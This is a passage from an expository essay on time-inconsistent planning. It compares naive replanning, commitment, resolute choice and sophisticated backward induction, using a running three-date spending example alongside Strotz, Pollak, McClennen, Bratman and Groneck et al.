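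Mukoyama traces the technique to work from the early 1980s, including Abel and Blanchard's 1983 model of saving and investment, Auerbach and Kotlikoff's 1983 study of taxation and national saving, and Judd's 1985 analysis of fiscal policy. More recently, for example, Kaplan, Moll and Violante used it to study monetary policy in 2018, and Guerrieri and colleagues used it to study the economic effects of COVID-19 in 2020.

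The method is popular largely because it is easy to compute. If a bill might or might not arrive at each of 20 dates, there are just over a million possible histories. Dynamic programming lets a single planner avoid listing them all, but in an economy with many different households, the economist also has to track how each history changes the distribution of wealth. After an MIT shock, there is only one history to follow. Boppart, Krusell and Mitman showed in 2018 that the results can also be used to approximate economies with recurring shocks. They treat the response to one small surprise as a derivative, then scale and add up such responses.

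Recording what is left takes more care in an economy than in the bill case. Share prices, for example, may jump on the day a policy changes, so the economist has to revalue everyone's assets before solving for the new path. Each household's new wealth depends on which assets it owned. The model does not determine this, because before the shock households expect the same return on every asset and have no reason to prefer one to another, so the economist has to assume who owned what. In a 2013 study of unemployment insurance, Mukoyama assumed that all households held the same mix, but he warns that this may be wrong because households might have chosen different portfolios if they had thought the reform was possible.

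### The jump at the date of the news

A surprise often causes a sudden change in spending. In the bill case, spending falls from 40 to 30 at date 1 and stays there. Someone who weights all dates equally and earns no interest plans level spending, so a change in that level suggests that the planner has learned something.

Spending jumps when the news arrives, even if the payment is due later. If the planner receives the bill at date 1 but does not have to pay until date 2, spending still drops to 30 at date 1 and does not jump again when the planner pays.

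With present bias, a naive planner who reconsiders continuously drifts away from the original plan from the start, so the path has no jump of this kind that could be matched with an event. We can therefore treat a sudden departure from a plan as evidence of a shock and a steady drift as evidence of the planner's own discounting.

However, the test can fail in both directions. People plan some jumps in advance, such as extra spending on a birthday, and a surprise may not change spending immediately. Suppose the planner learns at date 1 that savings will earn 44% by date 2. With logarithmic utility, the planner still spends 40 at date 1, because the wish to spend some of the gain now exactly cancels out the incentive to save more. With utility of −1/c, the planner spends 43.6 instead. Jumps may also offset one another in economy-wide spending, as in Mukoyama's example of a transfer between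 two groups, where one group's spending falls by exactly as much as the other's rises.

### Where replanning goes wrong

Replanning makes the best of the planner's current position, but that position may be bad because the planner expected nothing to change. In the bill case the loss is small, since a planner who knew about the bill would have spent 33.33 at each date and scored only slightly more than the naive planner's 32.73. If the bill were 60, the naive planner would spend 40/10/10 and score 13.33, while a planner who saw it coming would spend 20 at each date and score 20. The naive planner also buys no insurance, and MIT-shock models make the same assumption.

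The planner may have made irreversible choices at date 0. Suppose a bank offers a tiny bonus for locking away 40 until date 2. A planner who expects no shocks would accept, since the plan is to spend that 40 at date 2 anyway. When the bill arrives, only 20 is left to spend at date 1, and replanning cannot help because the locked 40 cannot be spent early. The path becomes 40/20/40, which scores 30 (ignoring the bonus).

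The naive strategy can lead to endless deferral if the cause is the planner's own discounting, as in the six-date table. Strotz thought this pattern was very common. He noted that the US Army offered volunteers leave starting the day they enlisted. They didn't need it to put their affairs in order, which they could have done before enlisting, but it attracted people who wanted the security of the army, though not yet. Deferral can also lead to too little spending. Strotz observed that if people gave more weight to the near future than to the present, they would save for a planned purchase and keep putting it off.

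Each deferral may look harmless to the person making it. *Modeling myopia* (Fujii, 2013) describes the owner of a non-renewable resource, such as an oil field, who can commit to a rate of extraction only for an instant. The naive owner chooses the current rate impatiently but expects to follow a sensible schedule from the next moment on. One instant's extraction barely changes the amount in the ground, but the lapses add up because the owner reasons the same way at each later moment. Fujii suggests that extraction permits with an expiry date may be useful when owners behave this way.

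People might learn from seeing their plans fail. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* models a naive person who faces the same problem repeatedly, observes what they did last time, and expects to do the same at later dates. In a problem with T periods, this person becomes fully sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds, because the last decision is already correct and each round corrects at least one earlier decision. By the same reasoning, one round is enough in the present-bias case, where T is 2. A person who went through 60/40/20 once and remembered it would correctly predict their behavior at date 1. But such learning is little help with decisions that people make only once, such as saving for retirement.

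### When replanning is exactly right

The naive strategy is optimal from the date of the shock onwards if the planner discounts exponentially, decides alone, and faces a shock that will not recur.

Under exponential discounting, the new plan still looks best at later dates, so one revision is enough. Without it, the planner has to adjust both to the shock and to a change in their own preferences. If the present-biased planner also receives the bill for 20, they have 40 left at date 1 and divide it into 26.7 and 13.3. At date 0, they would have wanted to absorb the loss by allocating 20 to each of the two dates.

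If several people decide together, replanning may reopen the question of how much each person's wishes count. A couple with different discount rates who replan from scratch after the bill, weighting both partners equally again, can change more than the bill requires. Other people who act on the original plan may also come to expect revisions and behave differently from the start.

Finally, the planner re-solves the problem as if the new parameter values will last. Suppose that a second bill for 20 arrives at date 2. The naive planner has already spent 30 at date 1 and has 10 left after paying, so the path is 40/30/10, which scores 18.95. A planner who had set aside 20 after the first bill in case of another would have spent 40/20/20 and scored 24. If the second bill never came, this cautious planner would have spent 40/20/40 and scored 30, compared with 32.73 for the naive planner.

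## Keeping to the original plan: the committed strategy

A planner may resolve to keep to the date-0 plan and then find there is not enough money to do so. In the bill case, the plan calls for 80 over dates 1 and 2, but only 60 is left. The planner also needs a rule for which date goes short, and the plan has none because at date 0 the planner assumed the money would be there.

The simplest way to keep to the plan is to spend the planned amount at each date until the money runs out. This gives 40/40/20, which scores 30. Reserving the planned amount for date 2 instead gives 40/20/40, which also scores 30. Cutting spending at both remaining dates by the same proportion gives 40/30/30, which scores 32.73, but replanning gives the same path, so this hardly counts as keeping to the plan.

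If the last date absorbs the whole loss, the cost of commitment grows quickly with the size of the bill.

| Bill at date 1 | Path if the planner keeps to the plan | Score | Path if the planner replans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40/40/38 | 39.31 | 40/39/39 | 39.33 |
| 10 | 40/40/30 | 36.00 | 40/35/35 | 36.52 |
| 20 | 40/40/20 | 30.00 | 40/30/30 | 32.73 |
| 40 | 40/40/0 | 0 | 40/20/20 | 24.00 |

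The score in the last row is 0 because −1/c falls without limit as spending approaches zero. Windfalls cause a milder version of the same problem. If the planner unexpectedly receives 20 at date 1 and leaves it all for date 2, the path is 40/40/60 and the score is 45. Splitting it evenly between dates 1 and 2 gives 40/50/50 and a score of 46.15.

In the other two cases the plan remains affordable, and keeping to it scores higher than replanning, with 40 against 36.92 in the impatience case (40/40/40) and 45 against 42.35 in the present-bias case (60/30/30). It must score higher because the score uses date-0 weights, and the date-0 plan is the best affordable path by those weights. The date-1 planner would still prefer to replan, and would give up as much as 8 of the remaining 80 in the impatience case, or 6 of the remaining 60 in the present-bias case, for the freedom to divide the rest.

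### Paths, rules and contingent plans

The committed planner does badly in the bill case largely because he or she committed to a list of amounts. Suppose the planner had instead committed to the rule found earlier by working backwards, which splits the money left equally between the remaining dates. The rule gives 40/30/30 in the bill case and 40/40/40 in the impatience case, and a present-biased planner who spends 60 at date 0 and then follows it ends up with 60/30/30. In all three cases, no other division of the money left at date 1 scores higher. Spending under the rule depends on the money left, so it adjusts to the bill, but not on what the planner wants at date 1, so impatience does not change it.

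A rule works less well when something it does not cover changes. In the earlier example, where the planner learns at date 1 that savings will earn 44% by date 2, an equal split gives 40/40/57.6, which scores 44.54. The best response, 40/43.6/52.4, scores 44.77, so the loss is small. The loss is larger after the doctor's news of a one-in-four chance of living to date 2. The date-0 planner would then have wanted to spend 53.3 at date 1, but the rule keeps spending at 40 because it ignores good reasons to spend sooner as well as impatience.

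A full contingent plan could include separate instructions for the bill, the higher return and the doctor's news. It is at least as good as the rule if the planner has thought of everything, but it requires much more foresight at date 0. Somebody must also establish at date 1 which event has happened, and a planner who has merely become impatient has a motive to falsely report bad news from the doctor. The rule works for the bill even if the planner never imagined one.

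### Making the plan binding

Strotz described two ways to precommit. A person can make the future action irrevocable, as Odysseus did, or can arrange a penalty for his or her future self.

A penalty keeps the planner to the original plan only if it is large enough. Suppose the planner in the impatience case has agreed to pay a fine for spending anything other than 40 at date 1. If the fine is 5, the date-1 planner pays it and divides the remaining 75 into 50 and 25. The path 40/50/25 scores 35.29, which is worse than the 36.92 with no fine at all. A fine of 9 works, because the date-1 planner would pay at most 8 to choose freely. But the same fine would also hold the planner to 40/40/20 after the bill, since paying 9 and dividing the remaining 51 equally would be slightly worse.

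People accept costs to bind themselves in this way. According to Strotz, low rates of return made many insurance policies and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that paid out in time for Christmas) hard to justify on financial grounds. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, add that Christmas clubs paid no interest for many years, so an ordinary savings account looked better in every respect. In the running example, a present-biased planner who foresaw the path 60/40/20 would be willing to give up about 7 of the 120 at date 0 to have the original plan enforced.

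Strotz's other examples include actors who hand their finances to a management firm, people who join the army, and people who marry in order to settle down. He expected them to regret these choices later, at least for a time, because otherwise they would have had no need to bind themselves. He also included the worker who pays off one oppressive debt and immediately takes on another. The worker can be expected to try to default later, but the debt works as a commitment because default is impossible.

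The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder example, a workplace scheme that starts in a month, moves part of each pay packet into a retirement fund, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. The delay matters as much as the penalty, because someone who gives notice today changes only next month's saving, and a present-biased person still wants to save when the saving is a month away.

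The economist Thomas Schelling came to the subject through bargaining. In work published in 1956 and 1960, he argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up options, just as a general can convince the enemy that he will stand and fight by burning the bridges behind his own army. The general wants to influence an enemy, whereas Strotz's saver wants to control a later self. In 1978 Schelling applied the idea to individuals, under the name "egonomics". Besides precommitment, he suggested deliberate delays and bright-line rules. A rule such as "no cigarettes" is easier to enforce against oneself than "fewer cigarettes" because it is clear when one has broken it.

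Strotz did not think all precommitment was desirable. He would trust a Mr Smith in the mid-1950s to weigh his interests in 1960 against his interests in 1970, and would let him bind himself accordingly, provided the arrangement did not begin for a couple of years. He worried about commitments that sacrifice future welfare for immediate pleasure, such as selling oneself into bondage, and noted that the common law has typically refused to enforce many contracts of this kind.

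Shefrin and Thaler object that nothing in Strotz's model supports this distinction. They imagine a man who prefers fish for dinner when he shops at 3 p.m. but always prefers meat by dinner time. Even though he knows this, it does not follow that he should buy fish. Binding oneself is sensible only if the earlier preference is in some sense the right one, as with a diner who always orders too much when hungry and surrounded by the smell of food. They model a person as having two sets of preferences at once, those of a far-sighted "planner" and those of a series of "doers" who care only about the present.

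The present-bias case resembles the restaurant, because at every date the planner overweights whatever is closest and can recognise this as a regular effect of closeness. The impatience case is more like the fish and the meat, because the weights change once and nothing in the example shows whether the earlier or the later weights are mistaken. The committed strategy scores higher in both cases, but the planner has an obvious reason to favour the date-0 view only in the present-bias case.

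Because precommitment is so useful, Strotz wondered why people do not use it more. His answer was that they are uncertain about both their future tastes and their future opportunities. People will make sacrifices to keep options open as well as to close them, and he thought the wish to keep them open had "overwhelming importance", especially for the details of future behaviour. A person might reasonably commit to saving a tenth of their income but not to a particular menu for a dinner in three years' time.

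### Keeping to a plan by resolve alone

Commitment devices use up resources, and some philosophers think a rational person can often keep to a plan without them. The best-known defender of this view is Edward McClennen, who called it resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he summarises the idea as a capacity to coordinate with one's future selves and to let deliberately adopted plans guide later choices.

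*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) illustrates the committed strategy with someone who wants to watch one episode of a television programme during a coffee break. Before the break, they prefer one episode to none, and none to two. After one episode they would rather watch a second, and after two they wish they had stopped at one. A naive person plans to watch one and watches two. A sophisticated person foresees this and watches none, although they would always rather watch one than none. A resolute person watches one and stops, as planned. The sophisticated person avoids the second episode only by giving up the first, which the resolute person does not have to do.

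Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007) uses three conditions from McClennen's book to show what each strategy gives up. The first requires a plan to remain acceptable while one carries it out. The second requires the same outcome whether one decides everything at once or in stages. The third, which McClennen calls separability, requires one to continue at each stage as one would choose if starting afresh from there. Someone whose preferences shift cannot satisfy all three. The naive planner abandons the plan, the sophisticated planner settles for a different outcome when deciding in stages, and the resolute planner gives up separability.

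As Verbeek notes, McClennen claims that resolute choice is superior only where the earlier and later selves agree on which outcome is best. The present-bias case does not meet this condition, because the date-1 planner prefers 60/40/20 to the original plan of 60/30/30.

The date-0 and date-1 planners would both be better off if they could keep to a compromise of 54/40/26 instead of following the naive path 60/40/20. The date-0 planner's score would rise from 42.35 to 43.63, and the date-1 planner would get the same amount at date 1 and more at date 2. But a date-1 planner who inherits 66 would rather spend 44 and leave 22. The path 54/44/22 gives the date-0 planner a score of only 42.18, so a date-0 planner who expects this has no reason to cut spending to 54.

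In the impatience case, the date-0 planner spent 40 without knowing that any change was coming, and gave up nothing in return for later restraint. Any departure from 53.3/26.7 is a loss to the date-1 planner, so resolute choice in McClennen's limited sense gives that planner no reason to stay with 40/40/40.

### Risks already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends keeping to a plan on different grounds. The argument concerns people who violate expected utility theory, which values a risky option at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

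The standard example is the Allais paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Before the draw, the person chooses what tickets 1 to 34 will pay. They can take $2,400 on all of them, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of them and nothing on the other. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whatever the person chooses. Many people take the $2,400 if tickets 35 to 100 also pay $2,400, but take the gamble if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. Expected utility theory does not allow this combination, because an outcome common to both options should not affect the choice between them.

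Now suppose the person chooses only after learning that the ticket is between 1 and 34. The remaining choice is identical in the two versions, so someone who considers only what can still happen must choose the same way in both, and will break one of the two plans.

Machina replies that people with these preferences should not consider only what can still happen. Someone who has just come through a 66% chance of getting nothing has, in a sense, consumed that risk, and what people have already consumed can affect what they want next. The past risk can therefore still affect how they value a further risk of 1 in 34. If preferences after the draw take account of the risks already borne, they agree with the preferences before it, and the person keeps to the plan. Machina thus rejects what decision theorists call consequentialism, which *Consequentialism in dynamic games* defines as the assumption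 that a person evaluates an act solely by the consequences it may induce.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports a similar conclusion. If people care about the risks themselves, as well as the outcomes, critics cannot show that following such preferences over time is irrational.

Machina's argument does not apply to the planner in the running example. That planner's utility adds up across dates and events, so a risk that did not materialize has no effect on later preferences. In any case, the argument supports following a contingent plan made by someone who knew about the draw, which is different from continuing to spend 40 after an unexpected bill.

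### Why act on a preference one no longer has?

The main objection to resolute choice is that it seems to require people to act against what they now want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would appear to "defy the very notion of preference". A person may care about keeping their word to themselves, but that concern is then one of their current preferences, so in keeping to the plan they are doing what they most want. Similarly, the objection does not apply to Machina's planners, because their current preferences already reflect the past. It applies fully to the impatience case, where the planner no longer has the date-0 weights and may see no reason to obey what critics call the dead hand of the past.

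The philosopher David Gauthier replies that we should assess ways of deliberating, and call an action rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it. Suppose two farmers, A and B, each need help with the harvest, and A's crop ripens first. If A will refuse to return the favour once his own crop is in, B will not help, and both will harvest alone. A does better if he is the kind of person who keeps an assurance. For Gauthier, keeping the assurance is rational if A would have done worse by never giving it. By the same test, the television viewer should stop after one episode, because without the resolution to do so they would have watched none.

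*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* argues that the extension fails. Farmer A wants the same things throughout, so the standard for judging ways of deliberating stays fixed, whereas the viewer's standard changes. After the first episode, the best way of deliberating is one that leads to two episodes, so resolve is a mistake by that standard. Similarly, in the compromise above, the date-1 planner would most like a procedure that persuaded the date-0 planner to save 66 and then allowed spending of 44. Gauthier later expressed some doubt about applying the argument to temptation.

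Another reply treats a person's successive selves as partners. The philosopher Natalie Gold applies team reasoning, in which group members ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". Willpower then means reasoning as the whole person instead of as the self of the moment. The 2017 paper on temptation questions whether cooperation can be shown to benefit every self if each self's current preferences are the only standard. It suggests that a tempted person's preferences may misrepresent what they really value. If those underlying values are stable, resisting temptation is rational simply because it serves them, and no special theory of resoluteness is needed.

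According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a planner should consider how things will look when the plan is complete, and should generally avoid changes they will regret. This suits the viewer, who regrets the second episode, but it is harder to apply to spending. At date 2, a planner who cares only about the present and future will wish that earlier spending had been lower, even after 40/40/40. Regret is a useful guide only if the planner gives past dates fair weight. Bratman allows that regret can sometimes be misguided.

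The question of whether a plan can itself be a reason to act is clearest when preferences do not change. In a puzzle published by Gregory Kavka in 1983, a billionaire offers a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, and the money arrives before it is time to drink. Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, describes two camps. "Globalists", including Gauthier and McClennen, judge the whole course of action and say that one can rationally form the intention and drink. "Localists", including Kavka and Bratman, argue that by the afternoon drinking brings only illness, so someone who knows this cannot rationally intend to do it. Fumagalli accepts the globalists' standard but argues that the answer depends on how far people can control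 their own intentions.

Verbeek is sceptical of defending resoluteness by its results. The defence depends on A being the best outcome, but someone's picking A from three options and C when offered only A and C does not show that it is. Verbeek concludes that naive, sophisticated and resolute planning can each be reasonable, depending on why the preferences are unstable. This seems right for the cases here, since the present-biased planner has a reason for restraint that the planner in the impatience case may lack.

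### Events the plan never considered

A resolute planner's plan from date 0 includes no instruction for the unexpected bill. Verbeek observes that requiring a plan to remain acceptable is plausible only if no unforeseen information arrives. If it does, the planner may no longer accept the plan, and would not have adopted it knowing what they know now. So resolute choice does not require 40/40/20.

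Bratman's account of intentions helps explain when a planner should not reconsider a plan. People have limited time and attention for deliberation, so they benefit from treating earlier decisions as settled. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman accepts that new information, or a change in what one wants, may justify reopening the question. The table of bills suggests a threshold for doing so. Ignoring a bill of 2 lowers the planner's score by about 0.02, which may matter less than the trouble of working out a new plan, whereas ignoring a bill of 40 leaves nothing for date 2.

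Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, defends a "modest plan conservatism" and notes that people may sensibly reassess a detailed plan in the light of new information while a more general plan continues to guide what they do. In the bill case, the planner gives up the intention to spend 40 at date 1 but keeps the intention to spend the money evenly. The detailed plan corresponds to committing to a path, and the general plan to committing to a rule.

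Some events may overturn the general plan too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes people who do not realise that they may have overlooked something from people who suspect that they have. The first group can prepare only by accident, for instance by choosing a rule that happens to cover the event. The economists Karni and Vierø propose that when people discover a new possibility, they should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones the same, though other theorists dispute this. A planner who thought a pay rise twice as likely as a pay cut would still think so after discovering that a bill was possible. This preserves part of the old beliefs but does not determine how likely another bill is.

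A planner who suspects that the list of events is incomplete can add a clause at date 0 that ends the plan if an unlisted event occurs. The clause has to exclude changes in the planner's own patience. Otherwise the date-1 planner in the impatience case could invoke it, since becoming impatient was not on the list either.

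## Planning ahead for a change at a known date: the sophisticated strategy

A planner who knows at date 0 that a parameter will change at date 1 can start adjusting immediately. If only money, prices or returns will change, the planner's goals will stay the same, so the planner only has to calculate the best plan. If the planner's preferences will change, the date-0 planner also has to predict what the date-1 planner, who will have different priorities, will do with the money.

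### When circumstances change

Economists can handle a known change of circumstances by two-stage optimal control, which splits the problem at the date of the change and starts from the end:

1. Find the best way to use the money after the change, for every amount the planner might have left by then.
2. Work out the total utility that each amount would bring.
3. Choose spending before the change, counting the utility from step 2 as the benefit of whatever money is left.

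Suppose the planner in the bill case knows from the start about the 20 due at date 1. A planner who arrives at date 1 with W will have W − 20 after paying, and will spend half of it at each remaining date. Each half gives utility of −2/(W − 20), so the total is −4/(W − 20). Since W is 120 minus date-0 spending, c₀, the problem at date 0 is to maximise

−1/c₀ − 4/(100 − c₀).

The best c₀ satisfies 1/c₀² = 4/(100 − c₀)². Taking square roots gives 100 − c₀ = 2c₀, so the planner spends 33.33 at date 0, pays the bill, and spends 33.33 at each of the other two dates. The score is 33.33, compared with 32.73 for the naive planner.

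The left side of the condition for c₀ is the gain from spending slightly more at date 0. The right side is the gain from having slightly more money at date 1, which economists call the marginal value of the stock. Both equal 0.0009 here. If they differed, the planner could do better by moving money from before the bill to after it, or the reverse.

In continuous time, the same reasoning implies that the marginal value of the stock must not jump at the switch. Dogan, Le Van and Saglam derive this condition in *Optimal timing of regime switching in optimal growth models* (2011) for infinite-horizon problems with several switches. They credit the two-stage method to earlier work by Tomiyama and others, which relied on stricter assumptions about how smoothly the value of the stock varies. With several known changes, a planner can solve the last stage first and work backward.

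A surprise bill makes spending drop from 40 to 30 at date 1. A foreseen bill causes no jump at date 1 because the planner has already made the whole adjustment at date 0. A foreseen change in returns also causes no jump at date 1. If the planner knows from the start that savings will earn 44% between dates 1 and 2, the best path is to spend 42.4 at dates 0 and 1 and 50.8 at date 2. This path scores 44.84, against 44.77 for a planner who learns of the return only at date 1.

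Spending can still jump at a foreseen date if money becomes more or less useful then, as with the birthday planner's spending of 30, 30 and 60. The marginal value of money does not change, because 4/60² equals 1/30². If prices are going to be four times as high at date 2, the planner spends the same amounts but consumes only 15 at date 2.

The planner must also be able to move money across the switch. Someone who has 60 now, will receive another 60 at date 2, and cannot borrow may want to spend 40 at each date but can only manage 30, 30 and then 60. Spending doubles at date 2 even though the payment was expected. Dogan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the stock never runs out.

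If the planner can choose the date of the switch, the Hamiltonian must also be the same just before and just after it, provided the date has no other effect on the problem. The Hamiltonian is current utility plus the value of the current change in the stock. If it were higher after the switch, the planner should have switched sooner. A firm or country deciding when to adopt a new technology, for instance, has to weigh faster growth against making old equipment obsolete and losing expertise in using it. This condition does not apply to the running example because nobody chooses the date of the bill.

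### When preferences change

Two-stage control uses one standard both to choose what happens after the switch and to value it. Two standards are needed if the planner's preferences are going to change, because the date-1 planner will divide the money by date-1 weights, while the date-0 planner values the result by date-0 weights. Game theorists solve such problems by backward induction, which starts from the last date, as dynamic programming does, but lets each player choose by their own preferences. Here the players are the same person at different dates.

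Suppose the planner in the impatience case knows at date 0 that the weight on date 2 will fall to 1/4 at date 1. Whatever amount W is left, the date-1 planner will spend two-thirds of it at once and keep one-third. The date-0 planner still weights all dates equally, so the value of W at date 0 is

−(3/(2W) + 3/W) = −4.5/W.

The date-0 planner maximises −1/c₀ − 4.5/(120 − c₀). The 4.5 would be 4 if the date-1 planner were going to divide the money equally. At the maximum, the money left over is √4.5, or about 2.12, times c₀. The planner therefore spends 38.45 and leaves 81.55, which the date-1 planner divides into 54.37 and 27.18. The path's score is 36.95.

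Although the date-1 planner will misuse the money, the planner saves more because extra saving is worth 12.5% more than it would be if the date-1 planner divided the money equally. Two-thirds of any extra saving will go to date 1, where it adds little, but the other third will go to date 2, where the planner expects to have so little that extra money is worth four times as much as at date 1. Spending jumps from 38.45 to 54.37 at date 1, even though the planner foresaw the change.

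In the present-bias case the date-1 planner again divides the money 2:1. The date-0 planner gives both later dates a weight of 1/4, so the value of leaving W is a quarter of what it was before, −1.125/W. W is therefore √1.125 (about 1.06) times date-0 spending. The date-0 planner spends 58.23 and leaves 61.77, which the date-1 planner divides into 41.18 and 20.59. This path scores 42.39.

| Case | Naive | Sophisticated | Date-0 plan, if kept |
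|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 40/53.33/26.67, scores 36.92 | 38.45/54.37/27.18, scores 36.95 | 40/40/40, scores 40 |
| Present-bias | 60/40/20, scores 42.35 | 58.23/41.18/20.59, scores 42.39 | 60/30/30, scores 45 |

The sophisticated planner makes up only about 1% of the difference between the naive path and the original plan. This is because the date-0 planner objects to how the later planner divides the money, and saving more does not change that division.

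Foresight helps more when there are more dates, because each self can correct for all the later selves. For the earlier example of a present-biased planner with 105 to spend over six dates, backward induction gives spending of about 27.4, 24.0, 20.3, 16.2, 11.4 and 5.7, whereas the naive planner spends 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5. The sophisticated path scores 16.04, the naive path 15.25, and the original plan 19.29. With six dates, foresight therefore recovers about a fifth of what the naive path loses relative to the original plan.

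A planner can foresee both kinds of change. If the present-biased planner also knows that a bill for 20 is coming at date 1, each self still spends the same fraction of what is left after subtracting the bill, so spending at each date falls by a sixth, to 48.5, 34.3 and 17.2.

### Strotz's own solution

Strotz proposed a different, incorrect way to find the consistent plan. He imagined that at each moment the planner controls spending over a very short interval, while spending before and after it is already fixed. The planner spreads the available sum so that marginal utility, weighted by the discount function λ, is equal throughout the interval. Because the interval is so short, only the slope of λ at the present moment, λ′(0), matters. Applying this to every interval in turn, Strotz concluded that marginal utility must rise at the constant rate −λ′(0) throughout the plan.

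A planner with exponential discounting at that rate would choose this path. Strotz therefore advised a planner who cannot precommit to replace the true discount function with the exponential function kᵗ, where k = e^λ′(0), and then plan as usual. This exponential curve is tangent to the true discount function at the present.

Strotz thought this was roughly how people become thrifty. He supposed that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to act on an exponential one instead. In his account, the splurges and binges "which we all know" happen when the original function briefly takes over. He also asked why the tangent should set the right value of k, but did not claim to have a complete answer.

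Treating the sum available for each interval as fixed is a mistake, because a planner who controls the next hour decides both how to spread spending over that hour and how much to leave for afterwards. The second decision depends on how much the planner cares about the whole of the future, which the slope of the discount function at the present does not determine.

In the running example, the closest equivalent of the tangent is to repeat the first step of the discount function, from 1 to 1/4, which gives weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/16. The resulting path is 68.6/34.3/17.1. The date-1 planner would follow it, because that planner divides any remaining sum 2:1. But the path scores only 41.14 by the true date-0 weights, which is even less than the naive path. The date-1 planner would also follow 58.23/41.18/20.59, which the date-0 planner prefers. Strotz wanted the best plan among those the planner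 would carry out, but here his method finds one that is not the best.

In a footnote, Strotz described two ways to divide time into separate periods. In the first, the planner chooses spending for two periods at a time and divides a sum between them, which matches his continuous-time argument. In the second, the planner chooses spending for one period and leaves the rest, as in the running example. Strotz put the second aside as "more complex and less fruitful in its implications".

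Robert Pollak took it up in *Consistent Planning* (1968). *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) used the one-period version to study national saving and introduced the discount weights that economists most often use to describe present bias, which are 1 for the present and βδⁿ for utility n periods away. The present-bias case has β = 1/4 and δ = 1. According to the economist Jose Encarnacion, Strotz seems to have accepted Pollak's criticism, but Encarnacion found Pollak's procedure "somewhat cumbersome" and looked for a simpler one.

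### What logarithmic utility reveals

Pollak's result on logarithmic utility makes the error easy to see. Suppose utility is ln c and the date-0 planner gives dates 1 and 2 the weights λ(1) and λ(2). Later selves will spend some fractions f₁ and f₂ of the money left, W. The date-0 planner's total utility is then

ln c₀ + λ(1) · ln(f₁W) + λ(2) · ln(f₂W).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this equals

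ln c₀ + (λ(1) + λ(2)) · ln W + a constant,

and f₁ and f₂ appear only in the constant. They affect how happy the planner will be but not how much he or she should save. The best choice is c₀ = 120/(1 + λ(1) + λ(2)), whatever the planner believes about the later selves. A naive planner, who is wrong about f₁ and f₂, therefore spends exactly as much as a sophisticated one. With present-bias weights, both follow the path 80/32/8.

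In continuous time, the equivalent rule is to spend the remaining stock divided by the total weight on the time left, as in the formula given earlier for the naive planner. This rule uses the whole discount function, while Strotz's method would apply the same formula to the tangent, which generally gives a different answer.

The difference can be very large. Take again the stock of 120 over ten years, with λ(n) = 1/(1 + n). The naive path given earlier, which starts at 50 a year and leaves 11 after five years, is also the sophisticated path. The slope of this discount function at the present is −1, so the exponential tangent to it there is e^(−n). A planner following Strotz's advice would start by spending at a rate of 120 a year, have 44 left after one year, and have less than 1 left after five, despite caring a good deal about the distant future.

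Selden and Wei note that, in the logarithmic case, a planner with a single, unchanging utility function could also have chosen the common path. In the example, weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 attached permanently to dates 0, 1 and 2 lead to 80/32/8, and a planner with those weights would never revise the plan. An observer could not tell this planner's behaviour from that of a present-biased planner, naive or sophisticated. Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973) complained in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making* that the behaviour of naive planners, looked at afterwards, "makes no sense from any point of view", but the logarithmic case is an exception.

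### Whether self-knowledge leads to more saving

In the running example, the sophisticated planner saves more than the naive one, but under logarithmic utility they save the same amount. Groneck and colleagues consider isoelastic utility, where ρ measures the dislike of uneven consumption, over any finite number of dates. They prove that the sophisticated planner saves at least as large a share of wealth as the naive planner at every date if and only if ρ is at least 1. When ρ is above 1, the sophisticated planner's share is strictly larger unless the planner is dynamically consistent or only the last two dates remain.

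Their proof for three dates is short. Let m be the fraction of the remaining money that the date-1 planner will actually spend at date 1, and let n be the fraction that the date-0 planner would like to be spent then. Sophistication changes the marginal value of saving by the factor

m · (n/m)^ρ + (1 − m) · ((1 − n)/(1 − m))^ρ.

This is a weighted average of two ratios, each raised to the power ρ. Without the powers, the average would be exactly 1. If ρ is above 1, the power function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average exceeds 1 whenever m and n differ. In the running example, ρ is 2, m is 2/3 and n is 1/2, so the factor is 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125, which matches the 12.5% found earlier. If ρ is below 1, the factor is less than 1 and the sophisticated planner saves less.

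For example, keep the present-bias weights and let ρ be 1/2, so that utility is proportional to the square root of consumption. The date-1 planner then spends 16/17 of whatever is left. The naive planner spends 106.7 of the 120 at date 0. The sophisticated planner spends 109.9, because it expects the date-1 planner to use savings badly, which makes saving less worthwhile.

Groneck and colleagues show that the discount function determines whether the two planners differ, but only ρ determines which of them saves more, whether they overvalue the present or the future. The gap between them does not keep growing with ρ, because when ρ is very large both planners want almost perfectly even spending. In the three-date example, both would then spend close to 40 at date 0.

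Groneck and colleagues suggest that, if self-aware people do save more, campaigns that teach people about their own inconsistency could usefully supplement financial incentives to save. The theorem supports this only for people with ρ of at least 1, and only under fairly simple conditions. It still holds with risky investment returns and a choice between assets, because spending remains a fixed fraction of wealth at each date. It fails if wages are uncertain or people cannot borrow, because an earlier self can then influence the fraction that a later self spends by saving more or less, and a naive planner does not notice this. Even the equality under logarithmic utility then no longer holds, and Groneck and colleagues correct an earlier claim by Salanié and Treich that it would hold with uncertain income at the last of three dates.

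### Defining the strategy in continuous time

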